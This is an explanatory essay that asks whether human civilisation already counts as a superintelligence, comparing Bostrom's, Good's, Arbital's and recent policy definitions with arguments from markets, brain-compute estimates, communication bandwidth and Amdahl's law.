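# Is human civilisation already a superintelligence, and is its knowledge too divided to count as one?

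## What would make a civilisation a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all fields. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use the word for a future machine, but a few people think that one already exists and that everybody alive is part of it. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) wrote in *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, "We don't need to build superintelligence because we did it already." He meant that humanity, with its shared stock of knowledge, is a superintelligence.

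Human civilisation is clearly a superintelligence in the sense that it can do things no individual can. Nobody could run a hospital alone, or make a pencil alone from a standing cedar and some graphite in the ground, but society does both every day. It is clearly not a superintelligence in the sense of a single mind that one can talk to, since one can hold a conversation with a scientist but not with "the scientific community".

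Neither side disputes the other's example, but they disagree about what makes something a superintelligence, and above all about what "human" means in "exceeds human performance". It could mean an average person, the best person in each field, or all of humanity working together. Whichever of these a candidate has to beat is its yardstick, and the same civilisation can far exceed one yardstick and fall short of another.

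### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His standard for comparison is the cleverest individual person. He chose this standard because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human designer could design a better machine than itself.

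Civilisation serves that purpose rather well. Producing a new computer chip took about 400 engineers in the late 1990s, and each generation of computers helps people design the next. Whether a society counts as a "machine" is a separate question. Good was plainly thinking of hardware, since he expected his machine to contain a vast amount of artificial neural circuitry.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, dropped the requirement that a superintelligence be a machine. He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. It could run on a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue "or what have you". A December draft, Bostrom (1997), gives nearly the same definition and then moves straight on to computer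 hardware. The revised paper adds a paragraph excluding companies and the scientific community, which the definition might well have covered otherwise, given the phrase "or what have you".

Bostrom excluded such groups because they "are not intellects" and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. He did not argue for the first claim, and this omission matters because the conversation example is weaker than it looks. A group can delegate conversation to one of its members, as the scientific community could by having a physicist speak for it.

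The visitor gets one physicist. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later work, gives a similar example. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop in the American chain Target, an employee can try to stop the thief as fast as any human could. But the company adds no problem-solving at that moment. It did any thinking about theft months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures.

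So a group can match its best member by delegating to them. That is enough to rebut "much worse", but not to establish "much smarter". If there are many fields in which a group can only match its best member, such as talking, reacting or comforting a child, Bostrom's exclusion still stands, though for a slightly different reason from his. The number of such fields depends on how one divides human activity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

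By 2014 Bostrom had changed at least the wording of his definition. His book *Superintelligence* uses "the best current human minds" as the standard and replaces "practically every field" with "many very general cognitive domains". Bostrom concedes that this passage, which the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes, is vague. The book then divides superintelligence into three forms.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A mind running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Civilisation is not a speed superintelligence, because although it may well finish many theses in an afternoon, each one takes a student years to write.

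A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. By Bostrom's standard, it would have to be at least as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. This definition removes the earlier objection that a group cannot be a superintelligence. Bostrom counts firms, academic communities, countries and "even humankind as a whole" as ordinary collective intelligences, but they would have to improve a great deal to become superintelligences. Having half as many people again would not be enough, nor would a teaching method that covered a six-hour school day in four hours. MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million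 times our population, would qualify. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

Bostrom defines the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, and he recognises that an earlier baseline would give a different answer. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age. On that basis alone, he writes, present humanity could count as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline". He also suggests that spoken language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, singly or together, gave boosts so large that another of the same size today would produce a collective superintelligence. If he is right about writing and printing, present humanity is already a collective superintelligence relative to people who had neither, though he does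 not quite draw that conclusion.

A society can be foolish and still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so the popular objection that modern society is not very bright does not rule it out. Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from wisdom, which he describes as getting the important things approximately right. An organisation could invent almost any technology and run almost any business, neglect the risks that might end it, and still have been a collective superintelligence until it collapsed.

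### Three tests

The definitions boil down to three different tests, and much of the quarrel comes from people applying different ones.

The easiest to pass is the **best-member test**: the group does better than the best of its members would alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write it as

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here x is a task, n is the number of members, and fᵢ(x) is what member i produces working alone on x, so max fᵢ(x) is the best solo effort. The interaction structure, I, is who reads and answers whom, and g is what the group produces under that structure. Comparing them requires scoring the group and the individuals on the same scale.

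Size alone does not get a group over the line. If the members never read one another's work, the group is only n separate individuals, however able they are. Li and colleagues tried the test on MoltBook, a social network of more than two million AI agents, by planting posts with hard problems in them. The network did worse than single leading models working alone, and most posts got no reply at all. (Whether human groups do any better is an empirical question with a long literature.)

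The formula is also easy to satisfy, and even a decent pub quiz team does so. It covers one task and requires the group to beat its best member by any margin, whereas Bostrom's 1998 definition requires a large margin on nearly every task. Testing many tasks also makes the formula harder to satisfy, because the best member may be a surgeon on one task, a number theorist on another and a storyteller on a third. The group then has to beat a combination of skills that no single person has. Civilisation is better than the best individual at running hospitals, but only equally good at telling stories.

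The word "alone" is also a problem, because a mathematician working alone still relies on a language, an education and earlier theorems, all of which came from other people. Without these there would be hardly any mathematics to score, but if they are allowed, the individual's score already reflects much of the civilisation it is being compared with. This matters little when comparing a committee with its members, since both benefit from education. When the group is the whole of civilisation, it is hard to see how anyone could run the comparison cleanly.

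Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence sets a stricter condition, the **outstripping test**, which requires a system to vastly outstrip every current cognitive system. Humanity cannot pass because it is on Bostrom's own list of current cognitive systems, and nothing can vastly outstrip itself. This follows from the definition, however capable civilisation is. The inhabitants of MegaEarth would also fail if they wrote the same definition and dated it to their own century.

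One could repair the test by removing humanity from the list and comparing it with the next largest systems, such as the United States or China. Even then, humanity might not pass. The whole world knows and can do more than any one country, but perhaps not "vastly" more, since a single country may hold a sizeable share of the world's scientists.

The last test is the **efficiency test**, from *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. An agent is efficient relative to a person if it never makes an error that the person could systematically predict, and never chooses a strategy that the person could see how to improve, given the agent's own aims. An agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity, in all domains, is "almost surely superintelligent". Another Arbital entry specifies that the comparison is with "every human and human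 group".

Efficiency requires the agent only to be at least as good as its yardstick, whereas Bostrom's collective superintelligence has to be far better. A thing can be at least as good as itself, so a civilisation could in principle be efficient relative to all its members and all their committees. Short-run prices on heavily traded stock markets come close to efficiency in one narrow domain, because hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they are too high or too low. Whether civilisation passes this test therefore depends on the facts, which makes it the most useful of the three tests for settling the question.

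Arbital holds that corporations fail the test of efficiency, because outsiders can often see a company's mistake years before the company stops making it. A commenter on the same page replies that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. People who worry about powerful systems usually mean systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and very little seems to change when those systems become smarter in every way. The reply seems fair. It doesn't show that corporations are superintelligences, but it makes ruling them out less important.

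### Whether only individuals can be intelligent

All three tests presuppose that a group can have intelligence. Much of the debate about AI implicitly assumes that it can't. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, by their underlying assumptions. One of these assumptions is individualism, which has two varieties. Ontological individualism treats intelligence as a property of a single person or system. Methodological individualism measures it by having one agent work alone. Most AI benchmarks combine the two, because they test one model by itself and credit the score to that model.

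They name Bostrom's 2014 book as an exception because it compares machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity" as well as with individuals. Humanity as a whole cannot take a test, though, and they point out that its combined capability "seems difficult, if not impossible, to operationalize".

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the choice between individual and collective intelligence as partly one of values, because it shapes what engineers try to build. A field that aimed to reproduce the abilities of whole societies might have produced quite different machines. This does not show that civilisation is intelligent, but it does show that anyone who rules civilisation out because it is not an individual is choosing a definition and should justify it, which Bostrom did not do in 1998.

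### How people use the word now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A signatory writing in Asia Times described it more precisely, as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

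On the scale in *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky 2016), "strongly superhuman" means better than all humans by a significant margin. "All humans" could mean each human individually or all humans working together. A horse, for example, may be stronger than each man in a village and still lose a tug-of-war against all of them together.

OpenAI has lowered its standard for superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had talked of a system more intelligent than "all humans put together", which clearly means humanity as a collective. According to Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) uses the term for AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. Fortune (2026) left out the part about help, which matters because a clever person is much harder to outperform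 with a good AI system than without one. Either way, the comparison is now with the best individuals. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says current systems already beat the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions, so the remaining question by this standard is whether AI can do the same across a broad enough range of tasks.

The lowest threshold is in a bill announced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarised by Sanders and Casar, covers any AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The quoted wording doesn't require the human used for comparison to be especially capable. Civilisation would easily meet the performance clause, because it includes humans who can do the tasks.

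None of these people had civilisation in mind. They want to regulate or prepare for a technology, and their definitions cover only AI systems. That excludes civilisation however clever it is, so the table notes separately how it would fare by their standards of intelligence alone.

| Definition or test | Yardstick | Present civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-member test (Li and colleagues) | Best member, one task at a time | Admitted on tasks such as running a hospital, though the test is for collective intelligence only |
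| Bill of 2026 (Sanders and Casar) | Human performance, which it need only match | Excluded as not an AI system; admitted on the yardstick alone |
| Collective form, Pleistocene baseline (Bostrom, 2014) | Humanity before the end of the last ice age | "Approaching" on population; arguably admitted once writing and printing count |
| Collective form as defined (Bostrom, 2014) | Every current cognitive system | Excluded by logic |
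| Speed form (Bostrom, 2014) | A human mind | Excluded |
| Definition of 1998 (Bostrom) | Best human brains in practically every field | Excluded: he names companies and the scientific community, and his grounds extend to civilisation |
| Policy paper of 2026 (OpenAI) | Smartest humans with AI to help them | Excluded as not an AI system; open on the yardstick alone |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Any one person | Open: depends on whether a society is a machine |
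| Quality form (Bostrom, 2014) | A human mind | Open: depends on whether a society can think what no person can |
| Efficiency test (Arbital) | All of humanity | Open: depends on the evidence |

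## The case that it already is one: society as a computer made of people

A computer takes in data, stores some of it, processes it by set procedures and puts out a result. The people in a society together do all of these things, and the case for calling civilisation a superintelligence starts from that similarity.

### The parts of the machine

On this view, society is a computer whose processing units are people. In *The Social Computer*, computer scientists Giunchiglia and Robertson (2010) count brains, bodies, buildings, roads, sensors and ordinary computers as the hardware, and minds, laws, social conventions and computer programs as the software. They admit that nobody can program a person, but laws and incentives can induce people to behave in particular ways.

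Giunchiglia and Robertson give the example of a flood in Trentino, a region of northern Italy with about 600,000 inhabitants. The police and the hospitals each pursue part of the overall goal, while most residents are trying to save themselves and their belongings. If the region has prepared well, few people die, although hardly anyone was aiming for that. Giunchiglia and Robertson compare this to a woman who jumps out of the way of a car, although none of her muscles has any information about the car. They were describing a future machine, though. They answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether societies already do all this, because real emergency responses are rather chaotic, while theirs would be repeatable and would improve with each flood.

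Speech and writing connect the nodes. Speech is quick but reaches only people within earshot, unless somebody records or broadcasts it. Writing takes longer but can reach people centuries later, so it also serves as memory. Libraries hold much of that memory, and institutions hold more. A hospital, for example, can keep sterilising its instruments correctly long after everybody who wrote the procedure has retired.

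Much of what people know never reaches a library. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, drew attention to "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle this week or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statisticians lose this knowledge because their totals have to combine items that differ in location and quality. In the computer model, this knowledge is memory that stays at the node, and a central authority can't simply copy it.

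A society needs procedures for turning all these scattered facts and opinions into decisions. In a criminal trial, the jury reduces days of testimony and argument to a verdict of one or two words. In peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who each check the parts they understand, and then uses their reports to decide whether to accept it. Neither procedure depends much on who takes part. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) point out in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots that different people can fill. Similarly, a program can run on any compatible chip.

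All such procedures throw information away. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call the results "lossy". A price, an election result or a figure for gross domestic product sums up what a great many people know, want and do, and nobody can recover the individual details from it. A summary that kept everything would be useless. But the loss can also do harm. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the problems behind that year's financial crisis were building up.

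### How a shortage of tin reaches people who have never heard of it

Hayek's example of such a procedure is the market for tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Hayek thought it very significant that it doesn't matter which. Either way, there is less tin for everybody else, and the question is who should go without.

Suppose three firms together buy 100 tonnes of tin a month at $20,000 a tonne. An electronics firm takes 30 tonnes and would pay up to $60,000 a tonne for all of it. A cannery takes 50 tonnes and would switch to aluminium if tin reached $30,000. A maker of toy soldiers takes 20 tonnes and would switch to zinc at $25,000. Then a mine closes, leaving 80 tonnes a month. At the old price the firms still want 100, so they bid against one another and the price rises. At $25,000 the toymaker switches to zinc, the other two firms want 80 tonnes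 between them, and the price stops rising.

A planner who wanted to lose as little value as possible would have made the same choice, since toy soldiers were the least valuable use of the metal. Written out, the planner's problem is to choose amounts x₁, x₂ and so on, so as to

maximise v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … subject to x₁ + x₂ + … = S

Here S is the supply of tin and vᵢ(xᵢ) is the most that firm i would pay for xᵢ tonnes. If firms can adjust in small steps, at the best allocation the last tonne is worth the same amount, p, to every firm that uses tin. To solve this directly, the planner has to know every firm's v. In a market where the price is p, each firm needs to know only the price and its own v, and it buys until one more tonne isn't worth the price.

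The toymaker's orders then push up the price of zinc, so people who use zinc but have never bought tin begin to economise. Somebody reopens a mine with poor ore because it is now profitable. Hayek traces the effects to "the substitutes of these substitutes", and marvels that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction when perhaps a handful of them know the cause. The toymaker could read about the mine in a newspaper, but wouldn't do anything differently.

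The American writer Leonard Read similarly argued in his essay *I, Pencil* (1958) that nobody can make a pencil alone. The loggers, the graphite miners and the people who mix the lacquer each know their own job, and few of them are even thinking about pencils.

A system can solve a hard problem without being intelligent. A soap film on a bent wire frame settles into a surface of minimal area, which can be hard for a mathematician to find. The tin market differs because the people in it think, each about a small part of the problem, and revise their part as things change. But the market still handles only one kind of problem, and does so imperfectly. "Value" in the formula means willingness to pay, so a rich collector of toy soldiers can outbid a poor town that wants tinned food. Prices may also leave out costs that fall on outsiders, such as those of carbon emissions, and Farrell and colleagues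 note that including them requires state action.

Hayek thought the market's great merit was that it let people "dispense with the need of conscious control", which is nearly the opposite of calling it a mind. Anyone who uses his example as evidence of a superintelligence must also claim that solving a problem counts as intelligent even if nobody, at any level, is thinking about the whole problem.

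### Eight billion processors and a narrow channel

The market is one procedure that this computer made of people runs. The whole computer has about eight billion processors, one for each person, and one might try to estimate its power from that number.

Estimates of a single brain's computing power are rough. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts about how many floating-point operations a second (simple arithmetic steps, written FLOP/s) a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. He finds estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is necessary. In *Communal Intelligence*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2019) makes a cruder estimate of 10¹⁷ operations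 a second by multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, by a hundred signals a second.

The table multiplies Carlsmith's range by eight billion. For comparison, it includes Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion to develop and that Carlsmith puts at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

| One brain (FLOP/s) | Eight billion brains (FLOP/s) | Equivalent in Fugakus |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | 200,000 |
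| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 20 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |

These numbers are less informative than they look. Whichever row is right, humanity has eight billion times the processing power of one person simply because there are eight billion people. Most of the operations are also duplicates. Everyone is keeping their balance and recognising faces, and adding up their efforts does not produce something eight billion times better at recognising faces.

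Carlsmith also warns that processors sit idle if the data they need can't reach them fast enough, and data moves very slowly between people. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research centre, explains how linguists calculated that figure for 17 languages. They multiplied the information in a syllable, which ranges from 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, by the number of syllables spoken a second. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the rate is about the same in all of them.

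Actual conversation carries less than that, because listeners can guess much of what is coming. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word was in its context, and found that conversational English carries about 13 bits a second. Writing is about as slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that an advanced typist produces 10 bits a second, since English is so predictable that each of the ten characters typed carries only about one bit. They estimate that a reader takes in 28 to 45 bits a second, but argue that people manage only about 10 in almost everything they do, from playing Tetris to memorising packs of cards.

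*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think that limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. The objection matters little here, because explaining an idea to somebody is deliberate.

If half of humanity talked while the other half listened, at 39 bits a second per speaker, all human conversation would carry about 160 billion bits a second. On Carlsmith's middle figure, each speaker's brain would perform some 26 trillion operations for every bit spoken. Parts of a single brain are far better connected. Zheng and Meister estimate that one optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits a second. A person who listened to conversation for eight hours every working day would need about four months to take in that many bits. Print and broadcasting let one speaker reach millions of people,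 but each person still takes in the words at the same slow rate.

However, the number of bits in a message is a poor measure of how useful it is. "Boil the water" takes about a second to say and has saved many lives. A price can also be useful despite being short. Picking one price out of a thousand takes ten bits, or less than a second of speech, and lets the toymaker respond correctly to the closure of a mine on another continent.

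So the narrow channel means that eight billion brains can't work together as closely as the regions of one brain do. People could still do nearly all of their thinking alone and share short conclusions. This should work well for problems that break into pieces with short answers, but badly for problems that somebody has to hold in their head all at once, because learning the whole problem takes years. The processing total doesn't show how many problems are of each kind, so it can't settle whether civilisation is a superintelligence.

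### Five versions of the claim

People compared societies to living bodies long before there were computers. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) traces the comparison back at least to Aristotle and finds it again in the founders of sociology, especially Herbert Spencer. In the 1930s H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that scholars everywhere would keep up to date. In Heylighen's own version, the police and the army are an immune system, the market is a control system that nobody runs, and computer networks are growing into a "global brain". He argues only that it is useful to model society as an organism. He isn't much concerned with whether it strictly is one, though if it is, he thinks it resembles a sponge or a slime mould more than an ants' nest. Wells and Heylighen both regarded the brain as unfinished. Several recent writers think it is already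 working, but they disagree about what it is.

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, writes that human intelligence is "contained not in our brain but in our civilization". His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues against the idea that a machine slightly cleverer than people would quickly redesign itself into something vastly cleverer. The quotation appears in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a passage-by-passage response by Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet sees a brain as one component of a system that also includes books, computers, mathematics and other people. That system has long been improving itself, at what he takes to be a roughly linear pace. On this view, no individual could build a superhuman AI, and no single AI could build a better one by itself.

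Chollet supports this by saying that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence, but that shows only that a brain needs a culture to develop. His comparison with the distant past is better evidence. A gifted person ten thousand years ago would have had much the same brain as a modern engineer, but would have grown up with one language of perhaps a few thousand words, no writing and not much to study. Most of the difference in what the two could achieve must therefore come from something other than the brain. But this doesn't show that the brain contributes little. No chimpanzee surrounded by civilisation has become an engineer, and Yudkowsky replies that a better brain might get far more done with the same tools.

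Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also starts from the gap between generations, and uses it to reassure people. When an audience member asked him in 2024 whether the prospect of making something smarter than any human scared him, he said that of course it did. But he said people are already far more capable than their great-great-grandparents, with almost no biological change, because of "the space between all of us", a scaffolding that each generation builds up for the next. "Society is an AGI as far as you can tell," he added, according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Smart AI and Society* (2024). He expects clever machines to add to the same scaffolding.

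He put it more soberly in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he called society "a form of advanced intelligence" (quoted in Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*). But the essay also says that superintelligence may be a few thousand days away, so he evidently doesn't think society is already a superintelligence. He needs only the weaker claim that people can live well alongside something smarter than themselves. Society is a decent but limited example of that, because it consists of people, who mostly want other people to survive, and a machine may not want that.

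Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years. He counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences, all of which have "capabilities that humans do not have on their own". His example, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, is the Kaizen system in Japanese factories after the Second World War. Line workers received selected information about the wider production process and used it to find ways to improve their own step. This mechanism differs from Hayek's because the toymaker needs only the price, whereas in the factory somebody has to decide what the workers most need to hear, and may guess wrong.

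Weyl also emphasises common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes" every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can act on it until a child laughs in public. In the computer model, the laugh changes what the crowd can do by changing what each node knows about the others, even though no node learns anything new about the emperor. Weyl thinks censorship and polarised social media damage common knowledge, so a society can become less intelligent even if its members forget nothing.

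Weyl's unusual test for intelligence depends less on whether a system completes tasks as a human would than on whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by its own logic. A corporation with an audit department would pass, but so, more or less, would a central-heating system with a fault sensor. This suggests that the test can explain why a corporation is intelligent but not why it is superintelligent. For that, Weyl has to rely on what corporations can do that no individual can.

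DeLong considers the superintelligence to be humanity as a whole, including the dead. He calls it an "anthology intelligence" because it collects the work of many people. He borrows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's idea that individual humans are not much smarter than other apes, but mature slowly and so have many years to learn what others have worked out. By about 750,000 years ago, the inhabitants of Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in what is now Israel, controlled fire, ate at least nine types of fish and made hand axes from giant stone slabs they had brought from a distant quarry. It is hard to believe that any one of them could have worked all of this out alone.

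The narrow channel does less damage to DeLong's version than to the others, because time can make up for bandwidth. A discovery that took a lifetime to make and a year to teach is still there ten thousand years later, provided that somebody keeps teaching it. DeLong is much less sure that the result is wise. He grants that the anthology is "supersmart" and then wonders whether it might only be "superstupid" with more power. (By Bostrom's definition it could be both.)

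Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new way of joining minds together rather than from an upgrade to individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language allowed people to inherit knowledge without rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy, and write that "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect the next explosion to be social too, with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents.

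The primates fit this history badly. In DeLong's outline, the brains of human ancestors grew from about 400 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, which is a considerable improvement in individual brains, even if life in larger groups caused it. Writing fits much better, since nobody thinks that Sumerian brains suddenly improved.

The scribe's ignorance of how the grain system worked also doesn't show that the system was more intelligent than he was. Someone can wind a church clock without knowing how it works, and the clock is not more intelligent than the winder. The evidence for the system's intelligence is that it kept track of more grain, for more people and over more years, than the scribe could have managed in his head. Evans and colleagues deny that intelligence is a single quantity, so they can't mean that the system was better than the scribe at everything, and he was presumably better at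 some things, such as conversation.

James Evans also co-wrote a paper with Farrell and colleagues that is more cautious about such systems. They argue that people tend to treat markets and states as agents because large institutions are hard to think about. In their account, only individual people notice that the world has changed, form new beliefs about it and choose new goals, and without them institutions would have nothing to transmit or organise. Evans's two views are consistent if "functionally more intelligent" describes only what the grain system achieved and leaves open whether it had aims of its own.

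### What the argument needs

All five versions rest on the undisputed fact that a society can do things no individual can. That fact makes society a superintelligence only if doing more than any individual can is enough to count as one.

Taken literally, the premise also applies to a telephone directory, which contains more numbers than anyone can remember, and to a pocket calculator, which is faster than anyone at long multiplication. Defenders can fix this by requiring breadth. People working together outdo any one person at physics, farming, surgery, law, shipping and much else, which is not true of a directory or a calculator. With that addition, the premise comes close to Good's standard.

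The argument still measures superintelligence against one person, and its examples of the tin, the pencil and the grain accounts show only that many people can do better than one. Someone who thinks a superintelligence has to outdo humanity working together, or think what no human could, can accept every example and still believe that superintelligence has not arrived. Altman seems to take this view, since he says that society is far smarter than any of us and that superintelligence is a few thousand days away.

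## The case that it is not: speed, quality and foreseeable mistakes

People deny that civilisation is a superintelligence on three main grounds. A society can do far more than any of its members and still think no faster than they do. It may also be unable to have an idea that is beyond all of them, and it makes mistakes that people can see coming for years. Most writers who raise these objections discuss corporations, and not all of their points apply to a whole civilisation.

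### More people, but no more speed

A thousand people can proofread an encyclopaedia much faster than one person can, because each of them can take a different part. They can't do the same with a proof in which every step uses the one before, since nobody can start on step ten until somebody has finished step nine. Computer engineers express this limit as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

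speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here n is the number of workers and p is the share of the work they can divide among themselves. The remaining share, 1 − p, consists of steps that must be done one after another. As n grows, p/n shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up gets closer to 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it.

Suppose a research project would take one person 100 years, and a team could divide up 95 years of the work but would have to do the other five years' work one step at a time. A team of 19 would finish in ten years, five for the divided work and five for the sequential steps. A team of 95 would need six years. All eight billion people on Earth would need five years and about a third of a second. Increasing the team from one person to 19 therefore saves 90 years, while adding everyone else on Earth saves just under five more.

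A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than a brain would get through that five-year chain in under four and a half hours. But no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, according to AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent*. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains that "speed does not parallelize".

The objection is weaker where the chain consists of waiting. If the five years are spent waiting to see whether patients recover, a faster mind would have to wait too. Its advantage would be largest in mathematics, programming and planning, and smaller in medicine or geology.

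Amdahl's law also overestimates how much large groups speed up work, because it ignores the extra work of coordinating people. If everyone in a team has to keep in touch with everyone else, ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Organisations avoid most of those conversations by using a hierarchy, but this causes other problems. *The UFAI among us*, a blog post that treats corporations as badly designed AI systems, describes them as good at passing information down and poor at passing it up.

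Organisations therefore tend to lose efficiency as they grow, but it's less clear that civilisations do. Commenters on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, an essay arguing that many organisations already exceed human intelligence, disagree. One says that organisations suffer from "severe diminishing returns". Another replies that cities are an exception, because they become more productive per person as they grow. A third suspects that this advantage would vanish if one counted the farms and roads outside the city, and a civilisation has to include its own farms. But diminishing returns mean only that each extra person adds less than the one before, so humanity may have had them for centuries and still become vastly more capable than any band of hunter-gatherers.

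### Ten thousand average physicists

AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein was thinking on a qualitatively higher level. Nobody can run that experiment, but a toy model shows why numbers may be a poor substitute for talent. Suppose each physicist proposes one theory, and the quality of the theories follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The group keeps the best one. For large n, the expected quality of the best of n theories is a little below

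100 + 10 × √(2 ln n)

and the square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly.

| People proposing a theory | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 139 |
| 1 million | 149 |
| 8 billion | 164 |

If a typical idea of Einstein's scored 150, ten thousand average physicists would match it about once in 350 attempts.

The model overestimates the group in two ways. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, although physicists who learned from the same textbooks tend to think of the same things. It also assumes that the group can tell which theory is best, which may take someone nearly as able as the person who proposed it. But the model allows only one round, whereas real physicists can try to improve the best theory so far, so the next round starts from 139 instead of 100. Einstein also built on earlier work. He used a geometry that mathematicians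 had worked out in the nineteenth century, which his friend Marcel Grossmann had pointed him to.

The example has a more basic problem when applied to civilisation, which included Einstein as well as average physicists and did produce general relativity. The objection counts against civilisation only if it is about ideas that no human could have, or that no human could recognise as good when somebody stumbled on them. Arbital suggests something similar when it says that some problems may require "one BIG brain" with fast connections inside it. Such a problem is hard to name because the people looking for one are human. A fairly close example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake but later came to appreciate.

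A commenter under AISafety.info's article sees no reason why enough ordinary people, cleverly organised, couldn't emulate a greater mind. This may well be right in principle, because if arithmetic can reproduce what a brain does, people can do that arithmetic. Carlsmith's middle estimate for one brain is 10¹⁵ steps a second. At one step a second each, eight billion people would need about 35 hours to simulate one second of Einstein's thinking, and about a million years to simulate the eight or so years he worked on general relativity. Ordinary people could perhaps reach a higher quality of thought this way, but too slowly for it to matter much.

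The essay on organisations quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the organisation now called MIRI. Like Bostrom in 1998, he objected that organisations don't outdo people at everything, and he gave composing music as an example. He added that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The essay answers that only the skills relevant to an entity's goals should count, and that organisations own warehouses full of computers. The first answer makes the test too easy, since a pocket calculator has every skill relevant to its purpose. The second is better, but the more of the thinking the computers do, the less the example supports the idea that people joined together are a superintelligence.

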